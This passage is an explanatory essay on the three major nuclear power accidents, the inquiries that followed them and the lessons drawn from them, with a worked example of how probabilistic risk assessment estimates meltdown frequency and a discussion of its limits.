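# How the nuclear power industry learned from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

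## The three accidents and why they are hard to learn from

Commercial nuclear power plants use the heat of splitting atoms to make electricity for sale. The industry began in the 1950s and now relies on about 400 reactors around the world. Three accidents dominate its history: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. After each one, governments, regulators and power companies investigated the causes, then changed how they designed, ran and inspected reactors, including many that had little in common with the one that failed.

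### Who owns, runs and regulates reactors

In most countries an electricity company, or utility, buys a reactor from a manufacturer and runs it under a licence from a national regulator. In the United States this arrangement dates from 1954, when Congress opened atomic energy, until then a government monopoly, to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) recounts that the same law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from it, and that these duties proved incompatible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the job of protecting the public in 1975. Utilities were at first hesitant to buy reactors. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) describes how General Electric and Westinghouse persuaded them in the 1960s by selling complete plants at a fixed price, at a loss of hundreds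 of millions of dollars, so a company could own a reactor without having designed any part of it. In the Soviet Union the state owned, ran and supervised the plants. Fukushima Daiichi belonged to a private utility, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, writes safety standards and sends expert missions, but it cannot license a reactor or close one.

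### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits into lighter fragments and releases heat and two or three more neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei. In a steady chain reaction, one neutron from each split causes another split. Operators keep that balance with control rods, which absorb neutrons, and they can normally stop the reaction within seconds by inserting all the rods. Water flowing past the fuel carries off the heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine.

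A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive and warm the fuel as they decay. At shutdown this decay heat is roughly 7% of the reactor's previous power, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*. It can fall to about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day, then declines much more slowly. A plant that sends 1,000 megawatts of electricity to the grid produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it still gives off some 200 megawatts just after shutdown and 30 megawatts a day later. Thirty megawatts boils away more than 40 tonnes of water an hour. The staff have to replace that water or remove the heat for weeks, and most of the equipment for doing so needs electricity.

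If the water level drops below the top of the fuel, steam alone cannot remove enough heat. The thin metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, swell and burst. At higher temperatures, the zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat, and eventually the fuel melts. Engineers call this core damage, commonly known as a meltdown.

Most designs put three barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the cladding; the steel pressure vessel that holds the core, together with its pipes; and the containment, a gas-tight shell around the reactor. These barriers are not fully independent. Heat that melts the cladding also threatens the vessel, and the hydrogen and steam from an overheated core strain the containment.

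### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the valve stuck open while instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed. Cooling water poured out through the valve as steam.

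No instrument showed how much water was in the reactor vessel, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The crew judged instead by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the circuit, and that level was high. They feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. Falling pressure made the main coolant pumps vibrate, and the crew switched those off as well. The water level in the vessel dropped. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. About half the core melted even though the chain reaction had ended within seconds of the first fault, but the containment held.

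### Chernobyl, 1986

Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses blocks of graphite to slow neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. In most of the world's reactors, the cooling water slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In the RBMK, the water absorbed neutrons, and the graphite kept slowing them even when the water boiled. More boiling therefore sped up the reaction, and this effect was strongest at low power.

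On the night of 25 April the operators were preparing a low-power test of whether a turbine, as it spun down, could drive the cooling pumps long enough for the diesel generators to take over. The reactor's power had fallen well below the planned level, so they withdrew most of the control rods to raise it. They began the test at 1:23 a.m. The pumps slowed, more water boiled and the power began to climb. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods came down and their graphite sections pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which strengthened the reaction there for a few seconds.

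The surge set off steam explosions that destroyed the reactor and wrecked its building. The reactor had no full containment, and radioactive material escaped for about ten days. UNSCEAR's *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), the main assessment by the United Nations' committee of radiation scientists, attributes the surge to improper operation of a reactor with design flaws, though investigators argued for years over how to divide the blame between the operation and the design.

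### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast of north-eastern Japan. The three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the site. Despite earlier warnings, the plant was protected only against much smaller waves. The water flooded the generators, the electrical panels and many of the batteries that powered the instruments.

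Without power, the staff lost most of their means of removing decay heat, and for much of the time they could not tell how much water each reactor held. Unit 1 began to melt that evening. Systems driven by the reactors' own steam cooled Units 2 and 3 for two or three days before failing. Workers tried to pump water into the reactors from fire engines. Hydrogen from the overheated cladding exploded in the buildings of Units 1 and 3, and hydrogen that had leaked from Unit 3 wrecked the building of Unit 4. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 all melted, and their containments leaked.

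### Releases, evacuations and deaths

The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced an international scale for nuclear events in 1990 so that governments could quickly tell the public how serious an event was. Levels 1 to 3 are for incidents and levels 4 to 7 are for accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. A rating can be based on the amount of radioactivity released or on damage inside the plant. Three Mile Island is rated level 5 because its core was ruined, even though very little radioactivity escaped.

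The Chernobyl figures in the table below are UNSCEAR's, and the Fukushima releases are UNSCEAR's 2013 estimates as Nuclear Engineering International reported them. A petabecquerel (PBq) is an amount of material in which a million billion nuclei decay every second. Iodine-131 loses half its activity in eight days and collects in the thyroid gland. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half, so it determines how long land stays contaminated.

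| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 released | about 0.0006 PBq | about 1,760 PBq | 100–500 PBq |
| Caesium-137 released | negligible | about 85 PBq | 6–20 PBq |
| Deaths from the explosion or acute radiation sickness | none | 30 | none |
| People who left their homes | about 140,000, mostly by choice and for days | 115,000 in 1986; 220,000 later | about 150,000 |
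| Event scale | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7, the highest level on the scale, although Chernobyl released somewhere between 4 and 18 times as much of these two substances.

The NRC says the two million people around Three Mile Island received an average dose of about 1 millirem from the accident, compared with 100 to 125 millirem a year from natural background radiation. Studies by Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh found negligible effects on health. The epidemiologist Steve Wing reanalysed the Columbia data in 1997 and argued that some cancers had risen downwind, but a dose that small would not be expected to produce a detectable increase.

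Doctors could confidently attribute only a few deaths to Chernobyl. Two workers died at once, and 28 of the 134 plant staff and emergency workers who developed acute radiation sickness died of it. UNSCEAR also counts more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were children or adolescents in 1986, 15 of them fatal by 2005. A substantial fraction of these cancers came from iodine-131 in fresh milk, and much of that harm was avoidable. The Soviet authorities gave no timely advice about milk, while Poland promptly handed out protective iodine.

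Estimates of the eventual death toll vary much more widely. A 2005 United Nations report put confirmed and projected deaths at around 4,000 in the worst-affected countries (LiberoReporter, 2026), and a World Health Organization study the next year gave up to 9,000 excess cancer deaths (UN News, *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*). Critics give far higher figures. *Remembering Chornobyl* (2026), from the campaign group Beyond Nuclear International, cites an estimate of 112,000 to 125,000 deaths by 2010 among the cleanup workers alone.

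Most of the disagreement is about very small doses. Forecasters usually assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, so they add up everyone's dose and multiply by a risk factor. UNSCEAR puts the combined dose to the population of Europe, including the three worst-hit Soviet republics, at about 255,000 person-sieverts. Multiplying that by a common factor in radiation protection, a 5% added risk of fatal cancer per sievert, gives roughly 13,000 deaths. Half of those deaths would be among 500 million people whose average dose over twenty years was about what people get from natural background radiation in six or seven weeks. Nobody could detect those deaths in cancer registries, and nobody has shown that such doses cause any. UNSCEAR declined to publish a projected total for that reason.

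The same arithmetic makes the estimate of more than 100,000 deaths among the recovery workers implausible. The 530,000 workers received a collective dose of about 61,000 person-sieverts, which implies about 3,000 deaths from radiation over their lifetimes. Ordinary causes would kill tens of thousands of people in a group that size over two decades, so the number of workers who have died is a poor measure of how many died from radiation. A long-run toll in the thousands is plausible on this evidence.

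At Fukushima, evacuation did more measurable harm than radiation. UNSCEAR's chair, Gillian Hirth, said in a release from the UN Information Service (2021) that no documented harm to residents' health could be directly attributed to radiation from the accident. The committee expects any future cancers to be too few to detect. Some Japanese scientists object that the committee's models underestimate how much iodine people breathed in during the first days. For compensation purposes, the Japanese government has accepted one worker's death from lung cancer as related to his exposure. Fukushima Prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster. Many of the dead were old people whom the authorities had moved out of hospitals and care homes.

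### Few accidents, many reactors

Engineers measure nuclear experience in reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The German safety organisation GRS counts 415 reactors now in operation, with an average age of about 32 years. Multiplying each age in the IAEA's *Age Distribution* by the number of reactors of that age gives a total of nearly 13,500 reactor-years for reactors up to 55 years old. Including closed reactors brings the world total to roughly 20,000.

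Twenty thousand reactor-years of operation have included very few disasters to learn from. Other nuclear accidents provide only limited help. UNSCEAR's *Report to the General Assembly* (2008) lists 38 serious radiation accidents at nuclear facilities between 1945 and 2007, but 26 of them happened at sites connected with weapons programmes, where the equipment and the work were different. Walker and Wellock relate that in 1956, when there was hardly any experience to draw on, the chairman of the American government's reactor safety advisers told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". There is now much more experience on which to base that judgment, though most of it comes from plants that never had a disaster.

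The three accidents also had little in common. A stuck valve and a crew misled by their instruments ruined the pressurised water reactor at Three Mile Island. The Chernobyl reactor ran out of control during a test because of physical characteristics that most of the world's reactors do not share. The boiling water reactors at Fukushima shut down correctly, but the tsunami then destroyed their power supply. The fixes for one accident would therefore have done little to prevent another. Three Mile Island and Fukushima both ended in a failure to remove decay heat, but the causes were so different that a utility could have fixed everything that went wrong at Three Mile Island and still lost its plant to a flood.

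Anyone drawing lessons from these accidents has to decide how general to make them. A narrow lesson, such as replacing a particular type of valve, is easy to carry out and check, but it protects only against a repeat of the same accident. A broad one, such as telling operators to expect the unexpected, applies to every plant but gives a plant manager almost nothing definite to do. The people who ran hundreds of other reactors needed lessons in between, and after Three Mile Island they had to draw them from a single accident.

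## How inquiries drew lessons from a single accident

Most organisations learn by doing something many times, comparing the results and keeping what works. A company that has had only one accident has nothing to compare it with. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) found that organisations in this position try to learn more from the one event they have. They study many details of it instead of only the outcome, let observers with different interests interpret it in different ways, and work out how it might have gone if something had been different.

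Three Mile Island was a single meltdown, but it tested a relief valve, an indicator lamp, a training course, a set of emergency procedures and a regulator's licensing rules. Investigators could examine each of these and then look for the same weaknesses at other plants. One accident can show that a sequence of failures is possible and expose faults worth fixing whether or not they caused the damage, but it cannot show how often the sequence will occur. Investigators often cannot tell which fault was decisive, because they cannot rerun the accident with one fault removed.

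March and colleagues also distinguish agreement from accuracy. An organisation needs a shared account of what happened before it can act, but that account may be wrong, and they do not claim that their methods guarantee agreement or accuracy. In the Chernobyl inquiries, experts quickly agreed on an account that they later had to correct.

### Three Mile Island: from large pipes to small leaks

Before 1979, American reactor designers and NRC staff worried most about a sudden break in one of the largest cooling pipes. They reasoned that a plant that could survive such a break could also survive a smaller leak. A large break would empty the reactor so fast that the emergency cooling had to start automatically, and the operators could do little. A small leak develops over hours, so operators have time to work out what is happening, but their actions can also make it worse.

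Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its 12 members came from a wide range of backgrounds, as Physics Today reported in *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. After six months' work, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the operators' actions were the main factor that had turned a minor fault into a serious accident. Much of its report explained why trained people had acted that way. Designers had concentrated on large breaks and neglected what operators would need during a slow leak. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew could not silence the unimportant ones. The gauges for the tank that collected water from the stuck valve were on the back of the control panel. The commissioners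 disagreed about whether control rooms needed complete modernisation, but all thought that a few fairly cheap changes would have helped a great deal.

The training had also prepared the crew badly. MIT Technology Review quotes Kemeny's recollection of a witness who ran operator training for a manufacturer. Asked for his most important improvement, the witness said he had barred engineers from teaching because they could not explain things clearly. Operators who learned procedures without much of the engineering behind them had little to fall back on when their instruments showed a combination of readings the procedures did not cover.

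The commission's best-known conclusion was that the fundamental problems were "people-related", a term that covered managers and regulators as well as operators. The commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing that it neglected overall safety. If a problem affected many plants, NRC staff could label it "generic" and license the next plant without solving it.

Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, led a separate inquiry for the NRC and reported in January 1980. His group also found that the main deficiencies were in management rather than hardware, and it was scathing about the lack of clear leadership at the NRC. *Three Mile Island: The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, compared the various investigations. It noted that NRC staff had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered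 most of them unimportant until the accident.

Kemeny's and Rogovin's groups largely agreed, but both studied the same accident, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than similar findings from two accidents would have been. Kemeny's commissioners acknowledged that they had not examined the whole industry and extended their conclusions to it only "to the extent that the institutions we investigated are typical". The groups also worked before anyone had seen inside the reactor. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote that the core could have melted. About half of it had melted in 1979, but engineers discovered this only in the mid-1980s, with cameras and drills. The findings about training and control rooms still held because they did not depend on the extent of the damage.

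### Chernobyl: one advisory group, two verdicts

In August 1986 more than 500 experts from 62 countries met in Vienna to hear Soviet scientists explain the Chernobyl accident. The Soviet delegation brought a two-part report, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986). The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) then spent one week writing the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually known as INSAG-1. The group identified the "human element" as the root cause. It said that operators had repeatedly broken rules and switched off safety systems, and that the reactor's tendency to gain power when its water boiled had magnified their errors. The group praised the Soviet scientists' frankness and found their explanation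 plausible, but warned that a report written so quickly would surely contain mistakes.

Six years later the group published a revised report, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7. It acknowledged that the group had not tried to work out alternative scenarios in 1986. The group had also lacked the evidence to judge whether the rules the operators had supposedly broken suited the reactor.

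The Soviet explanation began to look incomplete when analysts in other countries tried to reproduce it. Data from the Vienna meeting showed that just before the accident, the reactor's power was concentrated near the top and bottom of the core. Boiling appeared to have a weaker effect with that distribution, and some analysts could not make the power in their models rise as the Soviet scientists had described. They looked for something else that could have contributed to the rise and identified the control rods.

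A fully withdrawn control rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and its graphite section first pushed 1.25 metres of water out of the bottom of the core, which strengthened the reaction there. Engineers call this the positive scram effect, after "scram", their word for an emergency shutdown. Together with the effect of boiling, it was enough to produce a surge like the one described in Vienna.

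Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. Two Soviet investigations, led by N. A. Shteynberg and A. A. Abagyan, then gave INSAG much of the history. Shteynberg's commission reported that the effect was first discovered in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes to the rods, but never made them. An accident at a reactor near Leningrad in 1975 had also pointed to weaknesses in the design, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it. Yet the Soviet experts had said in Vienna that about 100 reactor-years of operating this type of reactor had produced nothing they would call a precursor. They had also announced that no control rod would in future be withdrawn beyond a set limit, without mentioning the defect that this would remedy.

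The new evidence also changed the case against the operators:

| What the operators did | INSAG's view in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Disconnected the emergency core cooling | A violation | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Ran all eight main coolant pumps | A violation | No document forbade it, though some of the flows were too high |
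| Blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | A violation; the shutdown would have saved the reactor | Normal procedure at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| Withdrew too many control rods | A violation | Still a violation, and more dangerous than the operators knew |

The last row matters most. The rules required the crew to keep the equivalent of a minimum number of control rods in the core. The crew believed this rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread, and did not realise that the boiling effect grew much stronger with fewer rods. The equipment that calculated the current figure was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to update and became unreliable around the time of the test. INSAG thought the operator probably did not know the figure when it mattered.

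INSAG still faulted the crew. The test plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat, but the crew could not get the reactor back up to that level, and they changed the test on the spot and ran it at 200. INSAG considered this the most reprehensible of their actions. But it now gave much more weight to the reactor's design, which fell well short of the Soviet Union's own standards, and to the regulatory system that had approved it.

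Some technical points remained in dispute after INSAG-7. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test and went to prison for his part in it, attacked the report in Nuclear Engineering International. He denied that the high flow of coolant had brought the water entering the core close to boiling, and said he had written to the head of the IAEA about this error in 1987. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the reactor, as the Soviet authorities had in blaming him.

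INSAG's main conclusion did not depend on whether the control rods triggered the accident. The group wrote that nobody might ever know that for certain. A failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have set off almost the same accident. The important point was that the rods could trigger one, and engineers could confirm that at any reactor of the same type without knowing exactly what happened at Chernobyl. When investigators have only one accident to study, a lesson of this kind is safer than one that depends on a particular reconstruction of events.

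### How "safety culture" entered the vocabulary

The term "safety culture" comes from INSAG-1. INSAG-1 called for staff at every plant to be constantly aware of the possible consequences of departing from procedure, and considered rules and training alone insufficient to produce this awareness. Its focus at that stage was mainly on operators, and it presented safety culture as a complement to discipline.

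In 1991 INSAG devoted a whole report, INSAG-4, to safety culture. The report defined it, roughly, as the characteristics and attitudes that make people put safety issues first and give them the attention they deserve. By 1992 INSAG was spreading the blame more widely and applying the term to designers, manufacturers, managers and regulators. It concluded that the Soviet nuclear industry had lacked a safety culture at every level. Kemeny's commission had made a similar argument in 1979, when it called for changes in the attitudes of the NRC and the industry.

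The idea of safety culture captures something that a list of technical causes would miss. The crew at Chernobyl ran the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with the emergency cooling disconnected, long before the test required disconnecting it. This had no effect on the accident, but it shows how lightly they took the loss of a safety system. However, an investigator who already knows that a reactor exploded will find signs of a poor safety culture, and would probably find some at a plant that ran without trouble for 40 years. To show that culture makes a difference, researchers have to assess it at many plants before anything goes wrong and then see which ones have problems.

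### Fukushima: three inquiries

Japan's parliament and cabinet each set up an inquiry into the Fukushima accident. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, chaired the parliamentary one, and Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer known for his studies of failure, chaired the government one. Both reported in July 2012. The IAEA published its own report in 2015, drawing on about 180 experts from many countries. All three concluded that TEPCO and the regulator could have foreseen the tsunami, partly because people had warned them, but were unprepared for it. They disagreed about how much damage the earthquake had done and gave different weight to the failings of the plant's staff, the company and the regulator.

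Kurokawa's commission said it could not rule out earthquake damage to safety equipment, in particular a small leak from the cooling pipes of Unit 1. Hatamura's committee found no sign that the shaking had disabled important equipment, and the IAEA's experts agreed. The disagreement mattered because if shaking alone could break a cooling pipe, higher sea walls and waterproof generators would not be enough, and every reactor in an earthquake zone would need to be reassessed. Japan's new regulator examined the question in 2014 and concluded that the tsunami was responsible. Most of the evidence supports that view, although radiation kept inspectors away from the equipment for years.

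Hatamura's committee gave the most detailed account of what the operator's staff did hour by hour. Staff believed for hours that a cooling system on Unit 1 was working when it had largely stopped. At Unit 3 they shut down an emergency pump before making sure they had a replacement. Kurokawa's commissioners gave less weight to such errors, which they attributed to the operator's failure to provide training or instructions for a long loss of power. The IAEA's experts blamed a widespread belief in Japan that the country's nuclear plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable.

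Kurokawa's commission was hardest on the regulator. It accused the government, the regulators and TEPCO of collusion and called the accident man-made. According to the Asan Institute, the nuclear safety agency answered to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, and most of the committee that reviewed the plant's safety assessment came from universities that received heavy funding from the industry. The IAEA's experts were milder, saying that several bodies had overlapping responsibilities and that the rules lagged behind international practice on reassessing natural hazards and preparing for severe accidents.

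In his preface to the English edition, Kurokawa went further and found the fundamental causes in the "ingrained conventions of Japanese culture". The evidence for that is poor. The Onagawa plant, owned by a different Japanese utility under the same regulator, was closer to the epicentre and met a wave of similar height, but it stood on higher ground and its reactors shut down safely. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, wrote that some of the factors behind the accident were not unique to Japan. The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014) quotes one such factor from a 2011 IAEA report, "insufficient defense-in-depth provisions for tsunami hazards". Defence in depth means several independent layers of protection, which any coastal plant can lack, whatever its reactor type.

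### Were accidents like these inevitable?

All of these inquiries assumed that better design, training or regulation could prevent the next accident. In his 1981 article on Three Mile Island, Perrow argued instead that some systems will produce accidents, which he called "normal accidents", however well people run them.

Perrow's argument rests on two properties of a reactor. It is complex, so its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is also tightly coupled, so a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others, leaving little chance to stop it. Valves, indicators and operators all fail now and then, usually harmlessly, but in a system with so many parts, small failures will sometimes coincide in a combination that nobody has imagined. The operators will not understand what they are seeing and will act on a more familiar explanation, as the crew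 at Three Mile Island did. Extra safety devices help, but each adds parts that can interact. Perrow also did not think that circulating large numbers of warnings among plants would solve the problem, since nobody can remember them all and recall the right one in an emergency.

Perrow also pointed out that owners have a motive for describing accidents in other ways. They would most like to describe an accident as a unique event that nobody could have guarded against. Failing that, they will describe it as the failure of one part, which engineers can replace. Two months after Three Mile Island, the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, gave this second kind of explanation, saying that one valve had failed and the operators had then not followed the correct procedures.

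Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, replied that Perrow's theory fits few accidents and does not fit even Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example. He argued that management failures, above all failures to pass on information, explain the accident perfectly well. He noted that this explanation also lifts the blame from front-line operators, as Perrow had wanted to do.

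On Three Mile Island, Hopkins has the stronger argument. A crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same valve failure in 1977 and made the same mistake without damaging the core, so the sequence could have been imagined and understood. Perrow knew about Davis-Besse, but he argued that a warning stands out from hundreds of others only after the accident. That is a fair defence of the individual engineers who missed it, but it also describes a poor system for handling warnings, which managers can improve. Fukushima fits Perrow's theory even less well, because a single flood knocked out the power and the staff understood that part of the problem very well.

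The larger disagreement is partly about the word "inevitable". Kemeny's commission used it to mean that, given the deficiencies it had found, an accident like Three Mile Island was bound to happen eventually. That left open the possibility of removing the deficiencies. Perrow meant that some accident would happen at some plant at some time even if the industry did everything right. This may well be true, but it would be true whether accidents happened once in a hundred reactor-years or once in a million, and society has good reason to treat those rates differently. Perrow did give one number, predicting about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in the United States within five years. Whether he was right depends on what counts as a near accident, though no American power reactor has melted down since. *High reliability organizations* (2019) contrasts him with the systems engineer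 Nancy Leveson, who analyses the same kinds of interaction but is more confident that people can manage them.

### Deciding whether an accident applies elsewhere

After each accident, every other country with reactors had to decide whether the same thing could happen at home, and many decided it could not. In 1983 the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that the design of the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, made a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island practically impossible. The sociologist John Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, cites this as an assurance that Chernobyl disproved. It was correct in a narrow sense, because Chernobyl was a different kind of accident, but it was still a misleading guide to the reactor's safety. The more general lessons of Three Mile Island, about training, control rooms and the study of operating experience, did apply to the RBMK.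 INSAG-1 credited Soviet designers with improvements made after reviewing the Three Mile Island accident, but in the foreword to INSAG-7 the IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on those general lessons.

NRC staff concluded in 1989 that the Chernobyl accident required no immediate changes to the rules for American commercial reactors, mainly because boiling weakens the chain reaction in American water-cooled reactors and a strong containment surrounds the reactor. They recommended further work on some subjects, including accidents at low power. The Department of Energy was more cautious about its N Reactor in Washington State, which made plutonium as well as electricity. Like Chernobyl's RBMK reactors, it used graphite and water and had no full containment, although boiling affected it differently. The department shut it down for safety work in January 1987 and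 never restarted it.

The NRC staff were right that no American power reactor could have repeated the surge at Chernobyl. But other lessons of the accident had nothing to do with the reactor's graphite-moderated design. INSAG noted in 1986 that building several reactors on one site raised important questions, such as how far the reactors should depend on one another and whether staff from an undamaged unit could help at a damaged one. At Fukushima 25 years later, the explosion at one reactor spread radioactive debris around the neighbouring reactors and hindered the people trying to save them.

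Downer thinks that such decisions follow a pattern. Experts assure the public that a meltdown is too unlikely to worry about, a reactor melts, and the experts explain why this should not affect confidence in their other assurances. He sorts the explanations given after Fukushima into four kinds and replies to each:

- The plant did not really fail, because the tsunami was larger than the one its designers had to plan for. The American Nuclear Society even suggested that Fukushima could count as a success, given the scale of the disaster. Downer replies that choosing the right wave to plan for is part of assessing the risk.
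- The plant was not typical, because it was old or because it was Japanese. Downer points out that the reactors were an American design, that 23 of the same type were still in use in the United States, and that regulators had repeatedly reassessed the type and declared it safe.
- The assessment was sound, but people broke the rules. Downer answers that people always break some rules, and that no set of rules covers every situation. An assessment that leaves this out is as faulty as one that gets the earthquakes wrong.
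- Experts have found the error and fixed it. Downer accepts that this makes assessments better, but nobody can tell how much better, or how many errors remain.

He accepts that a single failure does not always disprove a theory, since an amateur who finds that water boils at 98°C probably has a faulty thermometer. But he objects that the nuclear industry explains every failure this way, by blaming something other than the theory.

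Downer treats two claims as one, and only one of them deserves his criticism. Engineers can often check the claim that a particular accident cannot happen at a particular plant. They can calculate whether boiling speeds up a reactor and measure how high its generators stand above the sea. Onagawa shows that such a measurement can distinguish a plant that survives from one that does not. But Downer is right that ruling out one accident does not show that the plant's overall risk estimate is still sound. If the people who assessed Fukushima badly misjudged a hazard that others had pointed out, their colleagues elsewhere may have misjudged a different one. A review therefore has to ask why the assessors were wrong, as well as whether the same wave could reach the plant.

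If his objection to repairs means that fixing faults can never restore confidence, it is too strong, because airlines have earned a great deal of confidence by fixing what went wrong after each crash. Downer addresses this comparison in *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), arguing that experts can know a jetliner's reliability in a way that they cannot know a reactor's. Airliners of similar design fly millions of hours a year, so their faults show up in service and engineers can see whether the repairs worked. Reactors are fewer and more varied, and their operators cannot wait for a series of meltdowns to find out whether they have fixed the right things.

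## Estimating the chance of a meltdown from very few accidents

Nuclear engineers have to estimate the chance of a meltdown even though only a handful have occurred. They can calculate it from the failure rates of a plant's parts, or divide the number of past accidents by the reactor-years of operation.

Calculations and the accident record give very different estimates of how often major accidents happen. *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) compares a calculated frequency of 1 major accident in a million reactor-years with an observed one of about 1 in 10,000. With 400 reactors in the world, these frequencies amount to one major accident every 2,500 years and one every 25 years, respectively.

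### Calculating the figure from a plant's parts

Engineers call the calculation probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. It begins with a list of initiating events, which are faults that force the reactor to shut down, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. For each one, analysts draw an event tree. The tree branches into success and failure at every safety system that has to respond, and each path ends in either a safe core or a damaged one. To find the chance that a system fails, analysts draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. This lets them estimate the reliability of a system that has never failed.

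Here is a small event tree with invented numbers. A plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 per reactor-year. It has two diesel generators, and either one is enough. Each fails to start 1 time in 50, so both fail 1 time in 2,500 if their failures are independent. If at least one generator starts, electric pumps cool the core, and they fail 1 time in 10,000. If both generators fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core until the staff restore power, and this fails 1 time in 10.

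| Diesel generators | Cooling | Core | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one runs (0.9996) | Electric pumps work (0.9999) | Safe | 0.04998 |
| At least one runs (0.9996) | Electric pumps fail (0.0001) | Damaged | 0.000005 |
| Both fail (0.0004) | Steam-driven pump lasts long enough (0.9) | Safe | 0.000018 |
| Both fail (0.0004) | Steam-driven pump does not (0.1) | Damaged | 0.000002 |

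The two damaging sequences add up to 0.000007, or about 1 in 140,000 reactor-years. A real assessment does the same for thousands of sequences:

core damage frequency = sum over all sequences of (f × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ …)

Here f is the frequency of the initiating event, and each p is the probability that the next system fails, given everything that has already gone wrong in that sequence.

The example multiplied 1 in 50 by 1 in 50 without meeting that last condition. Two generators of the same model burn the same fuel, and the same crew services them. If 1 failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, they fail together about 1 time in 730, more than three times as often as in the tree. Suppose also that once in 5,000 years a flood cuts the grid connection and disables both generators, and that half of these floods also disable the steam-driven pump. Floods alone then damage the core once in 10,000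 reactor-years, 14 times as often as everything else in the tree. Adding a third generator beside the other two would make a total loss of diesel power 50 times rarer in the calculation, but the same flood would disable all three.

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives two examples of calculations that treat failures as independent. In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, reasoning that a reactor had three major subsystems and each would fail once in a hundred years. Fukushima Daiichi had 13 backup diesel generators. If each independently had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing 12 together would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Analysts now allow for shared causes, but to do so they have to know how often a large enough wave will come, which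 TEPCO got badly wrong.

*Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) describes a less obvious kind of dependence. The standard calculation multiplies the frequency of initiating events by the share of time that the safety systems are out of action. If a plant has one initiating event in 10 years and its protection is unavailable 1% of the time, the result is 1 accident in 1,000 years. But if initiating events are five times as frequent while the protection is down, perhaps because one storm or maintenance job causes both problems, the true figure is nearly five times as high. The paper concludes that calculated frequencies are too optimistic for regulators to use at all. This conclusion is too strong, because managers can also put off risky work while a safety system is out of service, which makes the calculated frequency too high, and analysts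 can treat storms and floods as initiating events in their own right.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

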